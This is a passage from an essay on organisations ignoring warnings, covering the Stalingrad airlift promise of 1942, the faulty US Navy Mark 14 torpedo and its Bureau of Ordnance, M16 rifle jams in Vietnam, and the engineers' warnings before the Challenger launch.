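A few hours later Jeschonnek's supply officer found a mistake in the figures. The Luftwaffe's "250 kg" and "1,000 kg" supply containers were named after the bombs they replaced on the racks and held only about two-thirds of those weights. Jeschonnek admitted the error to Göring and asked him to warn Hitler. Göring forbade him to mention it, telephoned Hitler to repeat the promise, and left for Paris, where he spent four days visiting art dealers and galleries.

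Jeschonnek admitted to Hitler that he might have spoken too hastily, and suggested that the army break out. Hitler answered that Göring had given his personal assurance.

Hitler spent most of the 23rd on a train to his headquarters in East Prussia, out of contact with the commanders at the front. Zeitzler passed on their objections, and Hitler called the commanders defeatists. According to Zeitzler, he also said that Sixth Army would hold out all winter if necessary, until a spring offensive relieved it. Jeschonnek's assurance had covered only the gap until Manstein arrived, and he had since withdrawn it, but Hitler was now relying on it for a siege that might last months.

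Early on the 24th Hitler told Paulus to hold Stalingrad and promised him another hundred Junkers transports. That afternoon Manstein told the High Command that a breakout was the safest course, but that the army could still be saved where it stood if the relief operation began in early December, the reinforcements arrived on time and the airlift met the army's needs. Hitler ignored the conditions and told his staff that Manstein agreed with him.

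Hayward concludes that a famous quarrel between Zeitzler and Göring, which many histories also put on that night, probably took place three days after Hitler gave the order, because Göring was in Paris until the 27th. The quarrel can't have been when Hitler decided, but it shows that he took Göring's word over Zeitzler's. Zeitzler recalled telling Hitler that the army needed an average of 300 tons a day, which meant carrying about 500 tons on every day when aircraft could fly. Göring, who did not know the figures, said he could do it. Zeitzler called this a lie, and Hitler replied that he had no choice but to believe the Reichsmarschall (Göring's rank).

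### Why the promise counted for more

Hayward gives two answers on whether Hitler heard the warnings. In a photo caption, he writes that Hitler learned only much later how strongly Richthofen had opposed the airlift. In the main text, however, he has Zeitzler passing on the front commanders' views before the order, and Richthofen's diary entry for the 25th records that Hitler had heard everything they had to say. Hitler probably knew what they thought, but had heard it only from a chief of staff he considered too anxious. If so, this is mainly a case of the deaf effect, though the people who failed to put Richthofen's call through made it easier for Hitler to carry on.

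By his own account, Göring felt obliged to promise the airlift whatever the figures were, so by Bayes' rule his promise should have barely changed Hitler's estimate of whether it could succeed. Yet Hitler gave the promise more weight than the estimates of the men who flew the aircraft, because Göring commanded the Luftwaffe and Zeitzler, who brought Hitler those estimates, was an army officer. When Zeitzler challenged the promise, Göring told him that he was in no position to give an opinion, although Zeitzler's staff had done the calculations and Göring had not. People in laboratory experiments also discount a reporter who lacks the official role.

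Anyone who knew how many aircraft the Luftwaffe had could check the commanders' claim in a few minutes, so Hitler didn't need to rely on how many of them made it. He could have objected that their warnings were not independent, since Richthofen had persuaded Weichs, Zeitzler and Jeschonnek.

### Aircraft and tons

Sixth Army first asked for 750 tons of supplies a day and cut this to 500 within a few days. Its absolute minimum was 300. The Luftwaffe's standard transport aircraft, the Junkers Ju 52, carried about two tons, and it took so long to load and unload that one trip a day was a reasonable assumption. In the autumn of 1942 only 30 to 40% of the transports in southern Russia were fit to fly. At 35%, the fleet would have to be this large:

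| Tons a day | Landings a day | Ju 52s needed, before any allowance for weather |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 150 | about 430 |
| 500 | 250 | about 710 |
| 750 | 375 | about 1,070 |

Weather would stop flying on many days, so the Luftwaffe would have to carry more on the others. The second row uses Zeitzler's estimate that delivering even the army's minimum would take 500 tons on each flying day. *The Stalingrad Airlift*, an extract from Hayward's book *Stopped at Stalingrad* (1998), says the Luftwaffe needed at least 800 aircraft. A fleet of that size could carry 560 tons on a good day, enough to deliver the minimum even if weather stopped flying on nearly half of all days.

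Richthofen's estimate was lower. *Stalingrad, Finale*, a chapter of a US Army history, records that he asked for 500 Ju 52s on 25 November, when he had 298. But the chapter also gives the aircraft's maximum load as one ton. If that figure is right for this route, every number in the right-hand column doubles.

The Luftwaffe could not have found 800 Ju 52s because, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Luftwaffe's Stalingrad Airlift*, it had only 750 in November 1942, a third of them supporting operations in Tunisia. Most of Richthofen's own transports were either unfit to fly or busy supplying his airfields and squadrons, so on 25 November he could spare only 30 for Sixth Army. He wrote in his diary that he had flown in 75 tons that day instead of the 300 he had been ordered to deliver.

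Deliveries never came close to the target for long. Military History Now's *The Stalingrad Airlift* (2022) gives a total of 8,350 tons between 24 November and 3 February, an average of 116 tons a day. That is 39% of the 300-ton minimum and less than a quarter of the 500 tons the army needed. *Stalingrad, Finale* gives averages of 90 tons a day for most of December and 120 for the first three weeks of January. By its account, the Luftwaffe reached 300 tons on only one day in December, the 7th. Historians usually put the Luftwaffe's losses in the airlift at just under 500 aircraft. Weichs's forecast that the airlift would meet a tenth of the army's needs was somewhat too low, partly because the Luftwaffe later sent more aircraft, but it was far closer than Göring's.

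Some historians doubt that the plan was hopeless from the start. William E. Hiestand argues, according to the publisher's description in FoxTale Book Shoppe's *Stalingrad Airlift 1942–43*, that the Germans in theory gathered enough aircraft but were defeated by maintenance problems, dreadful weather and a Soviet air blockade. Going by the table, 430 aircraft might have been enough if the weather had never stopped them and the Soviets had not shot any down. But Fiebig had warned Schmidt on 22 November that neither the weather nor the enemy was predictable. If Hiestand is right, the commanders may have overstated the shortage of aircraft, but their advice was still sound.

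### The airlift that had worked

In February 1942 Soviet forces surrounded six German divisions, about 100,000 men, near the town of Demyansk, between Leningrad and Moscow. *The Ghosts of Stalingrad* (Akins, 2004), a thesis by an American transport pilot, describes how the Luftwaffe kept them supplied by air. The divisions needed 300 tons of supplies a day. Colonel Fritz Morzik, who was in charge of air transport, calculated that this would take 150 serviceable aircraft. He had 220, but only a third of them could fly. The Luftwaffe took more aircraft from other fronts and from its training schools until, by Hayward's figures, it was using almost 500.

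Meeting the target took nearly all of them. Deliveries over three months averaged 276 tons a day in one account and 302 in Morzik's. The aircraft also flew in more than 15,000 replacement troops and flew out 22,000 wounded. The Luftwaffe lost 265 aircraft before ground forces reached the pocket in May. It also supplied about 3,500 men in a much smaller pocket at Kholm, mostly by dropping supplies and landing gliders in a street.

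These successes made Jeschonnek's assurance believable. They also gave Hitler a reason to distrust pessimists, because he thought his own "iron will" had saved his armies that winter. But supplying 100,000 men at Demyansk had taken almost 500 aircraft. At the same rate, 250,000 men would take about 1,250, far more Ju 52s than the Luftwaffe had.

Conditions at Stalingrad were also worse than at Demyansk. Soviet pilots near Demyansk had been few and cautious, and they never attacked the transports' bases. Morzik thought that one short, concentrated attack on those bases would have ended the Demyansk airlift. The Soviet air force was much stronger at Stalingrad, and by the end of November it was attacking Pitomnik, the main airfield in the pocket. Pitomnik was the only one of the pocket's seven airfields properly equipped for large operations, according to *Facts of the Stalingrad airlift*,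 which also draws on Hayward's book. The weather often differed between the two ends of the route, so pilots could take off under clear skies and find the pocket covered in fog. On 29 November, 59 aircraft set out and only 25 landed in the pocket.

The continuing Soviet advance also threatened the Luftwaffe's bases. Soviet tanks reached the airfield at Tatsinskaya on 24 December, and the Germans abandoned Morozovsk, the base closest to Stalingrad, on 5 January.

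Morzik later wrote that success at Demyansk had made people far too optimistic about air transport. The Luftwaffe had made up for its shortage of transports there by borrowing from the training schools, and it was still short of them when Hitler asked for a larger airlift nine months later. Colonel Hehir's skill at improvising had misled his superiors in Mesopotamia in much the same way.

Akins puts much of the blame on the Luftwaffe's organisation. It had no separate transport command, and Morzik, who also ran the instrument flying schools, had a different superior for each job. Akins suggests that a general in charge of transport could have stopped the Stalingrad airlift, because Hitler's circle would have had to listen to him. This may be too hopeful, since Richthofen, a celebrated commander and a favourite of Hitler's, could not get a telephone call through.

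### What a breakout would have taken

The airmen advised breaking out to the south-west. On 22 November Schmidt gave Pickert serious objections. The army was short of fuel, and it would have to attack an enemy on higher ground after abandoning its heavy weapons and 15,000 sick and wounded men. He expected a "Napoleonic catastrophe". Pickert called this nonsense and offered his light anti-aircraft guns, which his men could carry across the steppe.

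Weichs also expected heavy losses, particularly of equipment, but thought a breakout was the only real option. Paulus had asked Hitler on the 22nd for freedom to act if he could not form a southern front. He asked again on the night of the 23rd, explaining that he would first have to strip his northern front and move those troops south. All five of his corps commanders agreed with him, according to *Stalingrad, the Encirclement*, from another US Army history. One of them, General von Seydlitz, began pulling his divisions back without permission, and Hitler protested angrily.

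Nobody can know whether a breakout in November would have succeeded. Staying and breaking out both risked the army, so the simple comparison between stopping and carrying on doesn't quite fit. Hitler argued that if Germany left Stalingrad it would never take it again, and that giving it up would make the whole campaign pointless. That would have been a real loss, but it was a reason to stay only if the army could survive there, which depended on the airlift.

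Escape became harder each week. Manstein's relief force attacked on 12 December and reached the Mishkova river, 35 miles from the pocket, on the 19th. Hitler had heard that Sixth Army had only enough fuel to go 18 miles. Manstein asked him to let the army break out to meet the relief force, but Hitler refused, and neither Manstein nor Paulus would act without his approval.

On the 23rd Paulus told Manstein that he would need six days to prepare, 300,000 gallons of fuel and 500 tons of rations. The fuel alone would have weighed more than 800 tons. At December's rate of delivery, the Luftwaffe would have needed about a fortnight to fly in the fuel and rations, even if it carried nothing else. Three days later Paulus reported that his men were too cold, hungry and depleted to break out unless someone first opened a supply corridor to them.

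Hitler never withdrew the order. In mid-January, after repeated appeals from Paulus, he put Field Marshal Erhard Milch, Göring's deputy, in charge of the airlift, with authority over all the armed forces. Milch was the first person with enough power to claim the aircraft, fuel and ground crews needed to keep the original promise. By then the Soviets were overrunning the pocket.

### Göring, and the others

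Hitler mentioned an airlift to Paulus on 21 November 1942, before he first discussed it with Göring. Jeschonnek had given the first assurance the day before. In February 1943 Hitler admitted to Richthofen that he had promised Sixth Army supplies by air without Göring's knowledge. This sequence doesn't fit the usual story, in which Göring made a reckless promise to regain Hitler's favour and Hitler believed him. Manstein told it that way in his memoirs, without dwelling on his own assessment of 24 November, and many later historians followed him.

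Hayward blames Jeschonnek for answering rashly and for being too weak to get his correction accepted, but credits him for admitting the mistake. He holds Hitler and Göring equally responsible, and both more so than Jeschonnek. Göring behaved worst, since he knew the figures were wrong and hid it. But Hitler had dismissed Zeitzler's objections and Jeschonnek's retraction, so news of the smaller containers probably would not have changed his mind. Hitler seems more responsible than Göring, because only he could order a breakout.

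Hitler also had a personal reason to stay. In September he had told the German public that nobody would ever move his soldiers from Stalingrad, and he had boasted about the city again two weeks before Jeschonnek's visit. Hayward's explanation is that Hitler feared public humiliation, which is simpler than escalation of commitment. Humiliation would have made retreat worse for Hitler than for Germany. Hitler was also worried about North Africa, where the Allies had just landed, and the Luftwaffe used some 250 Ju 52s to carry troops to Tunisia while Richthofen was pleading for transports.

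Hayward does not include Sixth Army's commanders among the three men he blames, although his evidence suggests they were at fault too. Military History Now blames both them and Germany's senior leaders for stubbornness and ineptitude. Schmidt planned around an airlift that the Luftwaffe had told him it could not provide. Seydlitz finally put the case against the airlift in writing on 25 November, but he weakened it by claiming that even 1,000 tons a day would not be enough, just after the army's quartermaster had asked for 500.

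Paulus had orders to stay, and he twice asked for permission to leave. But unlike any of the air commanders, he could radio Hitler directly. On the 22nd, after Fiebig had twice warned Paulus's headquarters, Paulus told Hitler that he intended to hold his ground if he could close his southern front and receive "ample airborne supplies". A day later he wrote that timely and adequate supply was out of the question, but he didn't mention that the airmen who would have to deliver it had said so from the start.

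## The Mark 14 torpedo, 1941–43: a weapons bureau that blamed the crews

Simple arithmetic could confirm the warning about the Stalingrad airlift, but American submarine captains in the Pacific had a harder case to make that same year. They could report that a torpedo had not sunk its target, but they seldom knew why, and bad aim could explain a miss just as well as a faulty torpedo could.

The main weapon of American submarines was the Mark 14 torpedo, in service since 1931. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for it, and designed and tested it at the Naval Torpedo Station in Newport, Rhode Island. The torpedo had three serious faults when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and the Navy took about 21 months to find and fix them all. For much of that time, the Bureau told captains that their crews were to blame. Rowland and Boyd's *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World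 War II* gives a fairly frank account of the affair in its chapter *Torpedoes*, even though it is the Bureau's official history.

### Three faults that hid one another

The Mark 14 could travel 4,500 yards at 46 knots, or twice as far at 31.5 knots. It was meant to pass a few feet beneath the target's keel, where ships had no armour. A secret device, the Mark 6 exploder, would then detect the ship's effect on the Earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead, breaking the ship's back. The Mark 6 also contained a contact exploder in case the torpedo hit the ship's side.

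The Mark 14 ran about 10 feet too deep. It measured its depth from water pressure, and its designers had moved the pressure sensor back towards the tail. F. J. Milford explains in an article for the Naval Submarine League that water flowing past the tail of a fast torpedo presses on it less than still water would at the same depth. The sensor therefore registered too shallow a depth, and the torpedo steered downwards until the reading matched its setting. The error grew with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. A heavy warhead also pulled the nose down.

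The magnetic exploder often fired too early or not at all. It responded to a rapid change in the horizontal part of the magnetic field. The Earth's field points steeply downwards at Newport, Rhode Island, so that change is sharpest almost directly under a ship. Nearer the equator, the field is flatter, the change is more gradual, and its sharpest point is no longer under the keel, so an exploder that worked off Newport could easily fail in the South Pacific.

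The contact exploder failed most often when the torpedo hit its target squarely. Its firing pin had to slide at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. In a square hit at full speed, the sudden stop jammed the pin against its guides or bent them, so the pin struck too weakly or missed. A glancing blow put less force on the guides, so the pin could still work. The same mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo, but Milford estimates that the forces almost doubled at 46.3 knots.

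Each of the torpedo's faults hid the next. Torpedoes that ran far below a ship didn't hit it, which left the contact exploder untested, and they often passed too deep to set off the magnetic one. Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, more of them exploded early. The early explosions stopped when the Navy switched off the magnetic exploders, and captains then saw how many direct hits were duds.

| Period | Faults not yet cured | What captains typically reported |
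| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1941 to August 1942 | All three | Well-aimed torpedoes that seemed to pass under the target |
| August 1942 to June 1943 | Both exploders | Explosions short of the target, and some duds |
| June to September 1943 | Contact exploder | Direct hits with no explosion |

Fixing one fault could therefore increase complaints even as it improved the weapon. Suppose captains fire 100 well-aimed torpedoes with the magnetic exploder switched off. If 80 run under the target and 70% of those that hit are duds, the captains see 14 duds and six explosions. If the Navy then fixes the depth fault, all 100 hit, and the captains see 70 duds and 30 explosions, five times as many of each.

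Two faults sometimes cancelled each other out. A torpedo aimed at a ship's side might run too deep, pass under the keel and be set off there by its magnetic exploder, so the captain would report a success.

### Why peacetime tests missed them

A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, so the Navy wanted to recover the ones it fired in practice. Crews fitted them with exercise heads full of liquid, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedo floated. But the Bureau kept enlarging the warhead, from 507 pounds of explosive to 668, and the exercise heads no longer matched it. Crews also set practice torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging either. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, notes that these torpedoes carried an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and that the Navy counted a run under the target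 as a success.

The Newport torpedo station checked how deep its torpedoes ran with a recorder in the exercise head. Like the torpedo's own depth sensor, the recorder worked by water pressure, and it sat at a point where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount as at the sensor. The two instruments therefore agreed, but both were wrong. Testing the recorder in still water would not have exposed the error, because the flow caused it. The station sometimes fired torpedoes through nets, which gave an independent measure of depth, but the nets sagged and drifted. When the two measurements differed, the station trusted the recorder.

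The magnetic exploder sank a derelict submarine in a test on 8 May 1926. Rowland and Boyd say the first shot sank it, but the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two shots and reproduces a photograph of one passing under the hulk without exploding. Either way, the Navy did not fire the exploder at a target with a live warhead again before the war.

Secrecy made things worse. To hide the magnetic exploder from foreign navies, the Bureau issued a dummy version without the secret part. The fleet did not begin to receive the real one until the summer of 1941, so crews had no earlier chance to complain about it. Newport had also held a monopoly on American torpedoes since 1923, so few outside engineers saw its designs. Milford points out that secret work did not require such isolation, since the Naval Research Laboratory shared its radar work with the Army and Bell Telephone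 Laboratories in 1937.

There were warnings before the war. In 1938 half the torpedoes fired in a destroyer exercise off Coronado, California, malfunctioned, and many came up covered in mud from the bottom, 90 feet down. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling than to the mud. In 1939 a visiting physicist found four causes of early explosions and told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not testing the exploder properly. The Bureau ordered corrections, but they were inadequate. In October 1941 Newport found signs that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands.

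### Captains, inspectors and a fishing net

On Christmas Eve 1941, Lieutenant Commander Tyrell Jacobs of USS *Sargo* attacked several Japanese ships near the Philippines. Cox says Jacobs fired 12 torpedoes, the last four from a perfect position, while HistoryNet mentions eight fired at a transport. None sank a ship. Jacobs ordered his crew to disconnect the magnetic exploders, which got him into considerable trouble. According to HistoryNet, 97 torpedoes fired in the first three months of the war sank only three ships.

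The Bureau sent a team to Pearl Harbor in late January 1942. Matthews's *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (2011) quotes a submarine staff officer who watched the team's leader, Lieutenant Commander Walker, drill the crews. During one drill, Walker quietly turned a gyroscope backwards, which could have sent the torpedo off course, but the officer noticed and corrected it. According to the officer, Walker found no fault with the crews' work but blamed them anyway in his report. The officer had good reason to resent Walker, and his account is only one side of the story. But Matthews also says the team left without testing any torpedoes.

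Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, ordered Newport to test the depth again. Newport confirmed an error of four feet, and Blandy wrote to the submarine commander at Pearl Harbor about it on 30 March 1942. Newport attributed the error to light exercise heads, which accounted for those four feet but left about another six feet unexplained.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood took command of the submarines based in Western Australia that spring and believed his captains. On 20 June he had a fishing net hung in Frenchman's Bay, near Albany, and ordered a submarine to fire Mark 14s at it from 850 yards. The torpedoes tore holes in the net 11 feet or more below the depths the crew had set. American submarines had by then fired more than 800 torpedoes in combat, which had cost about $8 million at $10,000 each. Losing ten in the test would have cost little more than 1% of that.

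The Bureau rejected the result, saying Lockwood's men had not balanced the torpedoes properly. Lockwood repeated the test, again found an error of 11 feet, and asked the Bureau to run its own. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, also put pressure on the Bureau, which confirmed on 1 August that the torpedo ran 10 feet too deep. Captains could now allow for the error by setting their torpedoes shallower, though the Bureau did not yet know the cause.

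By then the Navy had removed several captains for supposed incompetence or timidity. Cox thinks that some of the removals were fair, but that bad torpedoes had made other captains look worse than they were. Rear Admiral Robert English, who now commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, had sided with the Bureau and complained of his captains' "lack of initiative".

### Switching off the magnetic exploder

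The argument over early explosions lasted much longer. Submariners thought about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2%. Both based their estimates on what captains saw through a periscope, and an explosion 50 feet short of a ship could look like a hit.

Officers asked for permission to disconnect the exploder, and the Bureau or their own superiors refused. NavWeaps says many captains disconnected it anyway once out of sight of land. According to HistoryNet, the Bureau had the base torpedo shop dab paint on the screws to reveal tampering, so some torpedomen got hold of matching paint. Cox adds that captains who disconnected the exploder exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes.

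This cheating was understandable, but it damaged the evidence. A captain who had secretly disconnected the exploder could hardly describe in his report how it had behaved. Because the Bureau had not believed them, captains sent in less truthful reports, which gave it better reason to doubt them.

In April 1943 USS *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven exploded early, and the attack lightly damaged only one carrier. The Bureau admitted on 27 April that the magnetic exploder tended to fire early when a crew set the torpedo to run at 12 feet or less. In May the Bureau suggested that the exploder arm after 700 yards instead of 450. King found this unacceptable and agreed with Lockwood, who now commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor, that the Navy should replace the device.

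Lockwood also pressed for action in Washington. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, he told a conference of submarine officers that if the Bureau could not supply working torpedoes, somebody should design a boat hook to rip the plates off enemy ships. Blandy, an old friend, accused him of trying to discredit the Bureau.

On 24 June Admiral Chester Nimitz, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect their magnetic exploders. (The official history dates the order to 24 July, but several other accounts give June.) The next day the Bureau asked him why. According to the Naval Submarine League, Nimitz replied that the device was ineffective, and that his captains could not in practice choose the conditions in which the Bureau wanted them to fire it.

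Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, Lockwood's successor in Australia, was outside Nimitz's command and kept the exploder in use for at least another five months. He had worked on its design as a young officer, so escalation of commitment is a plausible explanation. Rowland and Boyd say he was also dissatisfied with the exploder but feared that the Navy would abandon the whole idea if his submarines gave it up too. In September one of his captains, H. P. Hottle of USS *Grouper*, wrote in a patrol report that sinking ships was better than wasting good chances on "a really useless mechanism".

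### USS *Tinosa* and the cliff

On 24 July 1943 USS *Tinosa*, under Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit, found an unescorted 19,000-ton Japanese tanker. Daspit fired four torpedoes, and his sonar operator heard them strike the hull without exploding. Daspit chased the ship and fired two more from an awkward angle behind it. Both exploded and stopped the tanker, according to HistoryNet.

With the tanker now stationary, Daspit moved out to one side and fired single torpedoes at right angles to the hull from about 1,000 yards. He repeatedly wrote "Hit. No apparent effect" in his log, and watched one torpedo strike the tanker and leap out of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," he wrote, as quoted by NavSource. He fired 15 torpedoes, and only two exploded. Counts of the duds range from eight to 11 or more, depending on how many of the others are counted as hits. He took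 one remaining torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where the workshop found nothing wrong with it.

This was much better evidence than an ordinary patrol report. Estimating the target's speed was no longer a problem, and the crew had checked the torpedoes carefully. The only torpedoes that exploded were the two Daspit had fired from a poor angle, while those he had lined up perfectly failed. Poor shooting would have produced the opposite pattern, which suggested that the fault had something to do with square hits.

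Lockwood gave the problem to Commander Charles "Swede" Momsen, who found an underwater cliff to shoot at on Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island. On 31 August USS *Muskallunge* fired three torpedoes with live warheads at it. Two exploded, but the third was a dud. Divers attached a line to it so the crew could hoist it up, and men at Pearl Harbor took it apart. The firing pin had moved, but not with enough force to set off the charge.

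Momsen's team then fitted working exploders to ten dummy warheads and dropped them from 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven failed. Far fewer failed when the men tilted the plate to imitate a glancing hit. Lockwood could therefore advise captains to avoid hitting targets at right angles while his workshops made lighter firing pins, some from old aircraft propellers. USS *Barb* left Pearl Harbor on 30 September with 20 modified torpedoes, and by mid-October every submarine leaving the base carried them.

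### What broke the deadlock

The historian Clay Blair, quoted by Defense Media Network, wrote that the Navy had isolated all three faults after 21 months of war. The three disputes varied widely in length. The Navy confirmed the depth error about eight months after Pearl Harbor. Nimitz ordered the magnetic exploders switched off 18 months to the day after Jacobs's failed attack. The dispute over the contact exploder lasted only ten weeks, counted from *Tinosa*'s attack to *Barb*'s departure, although captains had complained of duds since the first weeks of the war.

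Lockwood knew little more about the depth fault than his captains already suspected. But he had submarines, torpedoes and a bay to test them in, and he was senior enough to do so without asking the Bureau. The Naval Submarine League believes he risked his career by doing this. Captains who experimented on their own were disobeying orders, as Jacobs found.

As long as the Bureau blamed every failure on the crew, more patrol reports of failures could not change its mind, but nobody could attribute a hole in a fishing net to a misjudged target speed. The Bureau's complaint about balance was reasonable, since a badly balanced torpedo can run deep. Unlike a general suspicion of crews, it was also specific enough for Lockwood to test by firing again.

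Even so, the two tests settled the matter only after King intervened. Bureaus such as Ordnance were semi-independent, and Defense Media Network says that even King lacked direct authority over them. A lower-ranking officer might have run the same net tests, found the same holes and still received the reply the bureau gave.

Nobody ran a comparable test of the magnetic exploder. Lockwood had reports from his captains and from decoded Japanese radio messages that mentioned torpedoes exploding early, which no one could blame on American crews. Nimitz could order the exploder switched off on this evidence, without knowing what was wrong inside it, because he commanded the ships that carried it. The Bureau then had to persuade him to switch it back on, but never did.

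### The Bureau's side

Rowland and Boyd argue that the Bureau trusted its earlier work too much, rather than covering up its mistakes, and that it kept receiving figures that supported this trust. In mid-1943 an inaccurate report from the fleet's own submarine command at Pearl Harbor listed more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, over 600 hits and just nine failures of the contact exploder, or about one failure in every 200 shots.

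Captains also overestimated their successes. In 1942 they claimed to have sunk 211 ships with 1,442 torpedoes, but Japanese records examined after the war confirmed only 109. Their skill varied too. Some reported hits from more than 60% of their shots and others from less than 10%, using the same weapon in the same waters. The Bureau had good reason to think that human error caused many misses, but it was wrong to treat this as evidence against a fault in the torpedo, since both could be true.

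The Bureau helped to fix the firing pin, so Blair was too harsh when he wrote that the men in the field had cured every fault against its stubborn opposition. It had recommended a stronger spring for the pin before the end of 1942. While Momsen was firing torpedoes at a cliff, the Bureau was firing them at armour plates in Chesapeake Bay, and it found the same fault. The final design combined the Bureau's stronger spring with the submariners' lighter pin. Milford, who is otherwise severe on the Bureau, agrees that it responded promptly to this fault and that submariners exaggerated their part in fixing it. According to HistoryNet, however, the Bureau had earlier consulted Albert Einstein, who concluded from the blueprints that the impact was distorting the firing pin, and it did not follow his advice.

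*A New Perspective* goes further and argues that the better exploders the Bureau developed later in the war should help to clear its name. The exploders do show that the Bureau learned, but the manuals and descriptions the paper cites date from October 1944 and 1945, so they provide little evidence of how the Bureau treated captains in 1942.

The harshest criticism of Newport may have come from Blandy, who wrote to the station in 1943 that much of the work it was doing "could and should have been accomplished years ago". As far as the Bureau's records showed, nobody there or at Newport had questioned a design that lacked proper tests. He ordered that the Navy never again adopt a torpedo device as standard without first testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

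The German navy's torpedoes had much the same faults. They ran at the wrong depth, their magnetic exploders were unreliable, and their contact exploders failed at certain angles. According to Milford, officials ashore also responded in many of the same ways. The German navy court-martialled and punished four senior officers.

### Dirty rifles in Vietnam

The US Army gave its soldiers a similar answer in the 1960s, when the new M16 rifle jammed in combat in Vietnam. The Army had learned in 1964 that the chemical company Du Pont could not mass-produce the original powder for the rifle's ammunition to the required standard. Time's *Powder Pains* reported that most of the ammunition thereafter used a different type, ball propellant, from another manufacturer, and called this powder the root of the trouble. In later tests, however, rifles with a new buffer, the part that cushions the bolt's recoil,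 were more reliable with ball propellant than with the original type of powder.

Soldiers who complained were told they were not cleaning their rifles. Hadzima, a veteran who published extracts from the later congressional hearings, recalls that they got the same answer when rifles with the new buffer kept jamming. The charge had some truth. WeaponsMan quotes an Army account of a team that toured Vietnam in 1966 to teach maintenance. The team inspected its students' rifles and found them all poorly maintained, except those of two airborne brigades and a special forces group.

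But much of the poor cleaning was also the Army's fault, because it had not prepared soldiers to look after the M16. A book reviewed by HistoryNet says that the first cleaning instructions did not arrive until mid-1967, and AmmoLand's *Story Behind the M16 Comic Book Manual* (2019) mentions whole units that received their rifles ten days before leaving for Vietnam.

In the journalist James Fallows's account of the M16 affair, in an article featured by Bunk, no commander did what Lockwood did. Instead, soldiers wrote to their parents, who sent the letters to their congressmen. According to the Army's M16 Rifle Review Panel, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee appointed a subcommittee under Representative Richard Ichord on 3 May 1967. The subcommittee held hearings from May to August. On 28 August, six days after the last hearing, the Defense Department acknowledged a "serious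 increase in frequency of malfunctions", as quoted in RallyPoint's *23 May This Day in US Military History*. The subcommittee reported in October. Bartocci writes in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review* that the hearings exposed gross negligence and led to proper repairs.

Time thought the jamming was less severe than some critics claimed, but serious enough for the Defense Department to order changes to all the services' M16s, including about 135,000 in Vietnam. The Army could have tested the two explanations against each other much earlier by cleaning a batch of rifles to the same standard and firing half of them with each powder.

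## Challenger, 1986: engineers asked to prove that a launch was unsafe

On 27 January 1986, engineers advised NASA, the American space agency, not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning, because cold weather might stop the rubber seals in its booster rockets from working. They had one night to make their case, whereas a few weeks of testing could have settled the arguments over torpedoes and rifles. Their managers overruled them before midnight. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

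President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former Secretary of State, to investigate. The commission traced the accident to the seals in a joint between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster. It also questioned the main participants in the argument the night before the launch and printed much of their testimony.

### Why cold mattered

Morton Thiokol built the booster motors in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Each motor consisted of four stacked steel segments. A tongue on one segment fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings ran round this "field joint" to keep in the hot gas. When the motor ignited, the rising pressure had to push the primary ring into the gap to seal it. The secondary ring was a backup.

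Tests in 1977 showed that the pressure bent the tongue and slot apart, which Thiokol's designers had not expected. The gap opened by up to 0.052 inches, so the rings had to spring out fast enough to follow the metal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, told the Presidential Commission that a ring had a good chance of sealing in the first 170 milliseconds and a much poorer one after that. Cold rubber is harder and slower to move, and he compared using it to seal the gap to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

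His colleague Arnold Thompson measured the effect in early 1985. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation*, which Boisjoly wrote with three others, Thompson squeezed a ring between two plates and then drew the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes.

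These results looked bad, but a ring in a real motor had gas pressure behind it. Thiokol had fired test motors with joints at 40, 45 and 49°F and found no damage to the rings. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, also cited two tests in which a full-sized ring had sealed at 30°F, though not in a real joint.

### Damage that became acceptable

The first people to object to the joint worked for NASA. In October 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol didn't believe the tests showed a serious problem. Ray then wrote two memos for his superior to sign, and in the second he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received them.

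In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle, with no reliable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so the agency waived that requirement for the joint the following March. Michael Weeks, the official who approved the waiver, testified that people in the programme had thought the boosters "one of the least worrisome things".

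Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. After further damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches and showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA accepted this as a safety margin and kept flying.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a known fault as normal because it has done no great harm so far. This could happen even when the damage varied, because the engineers judged each new case against expectations that earlier cases had changed.

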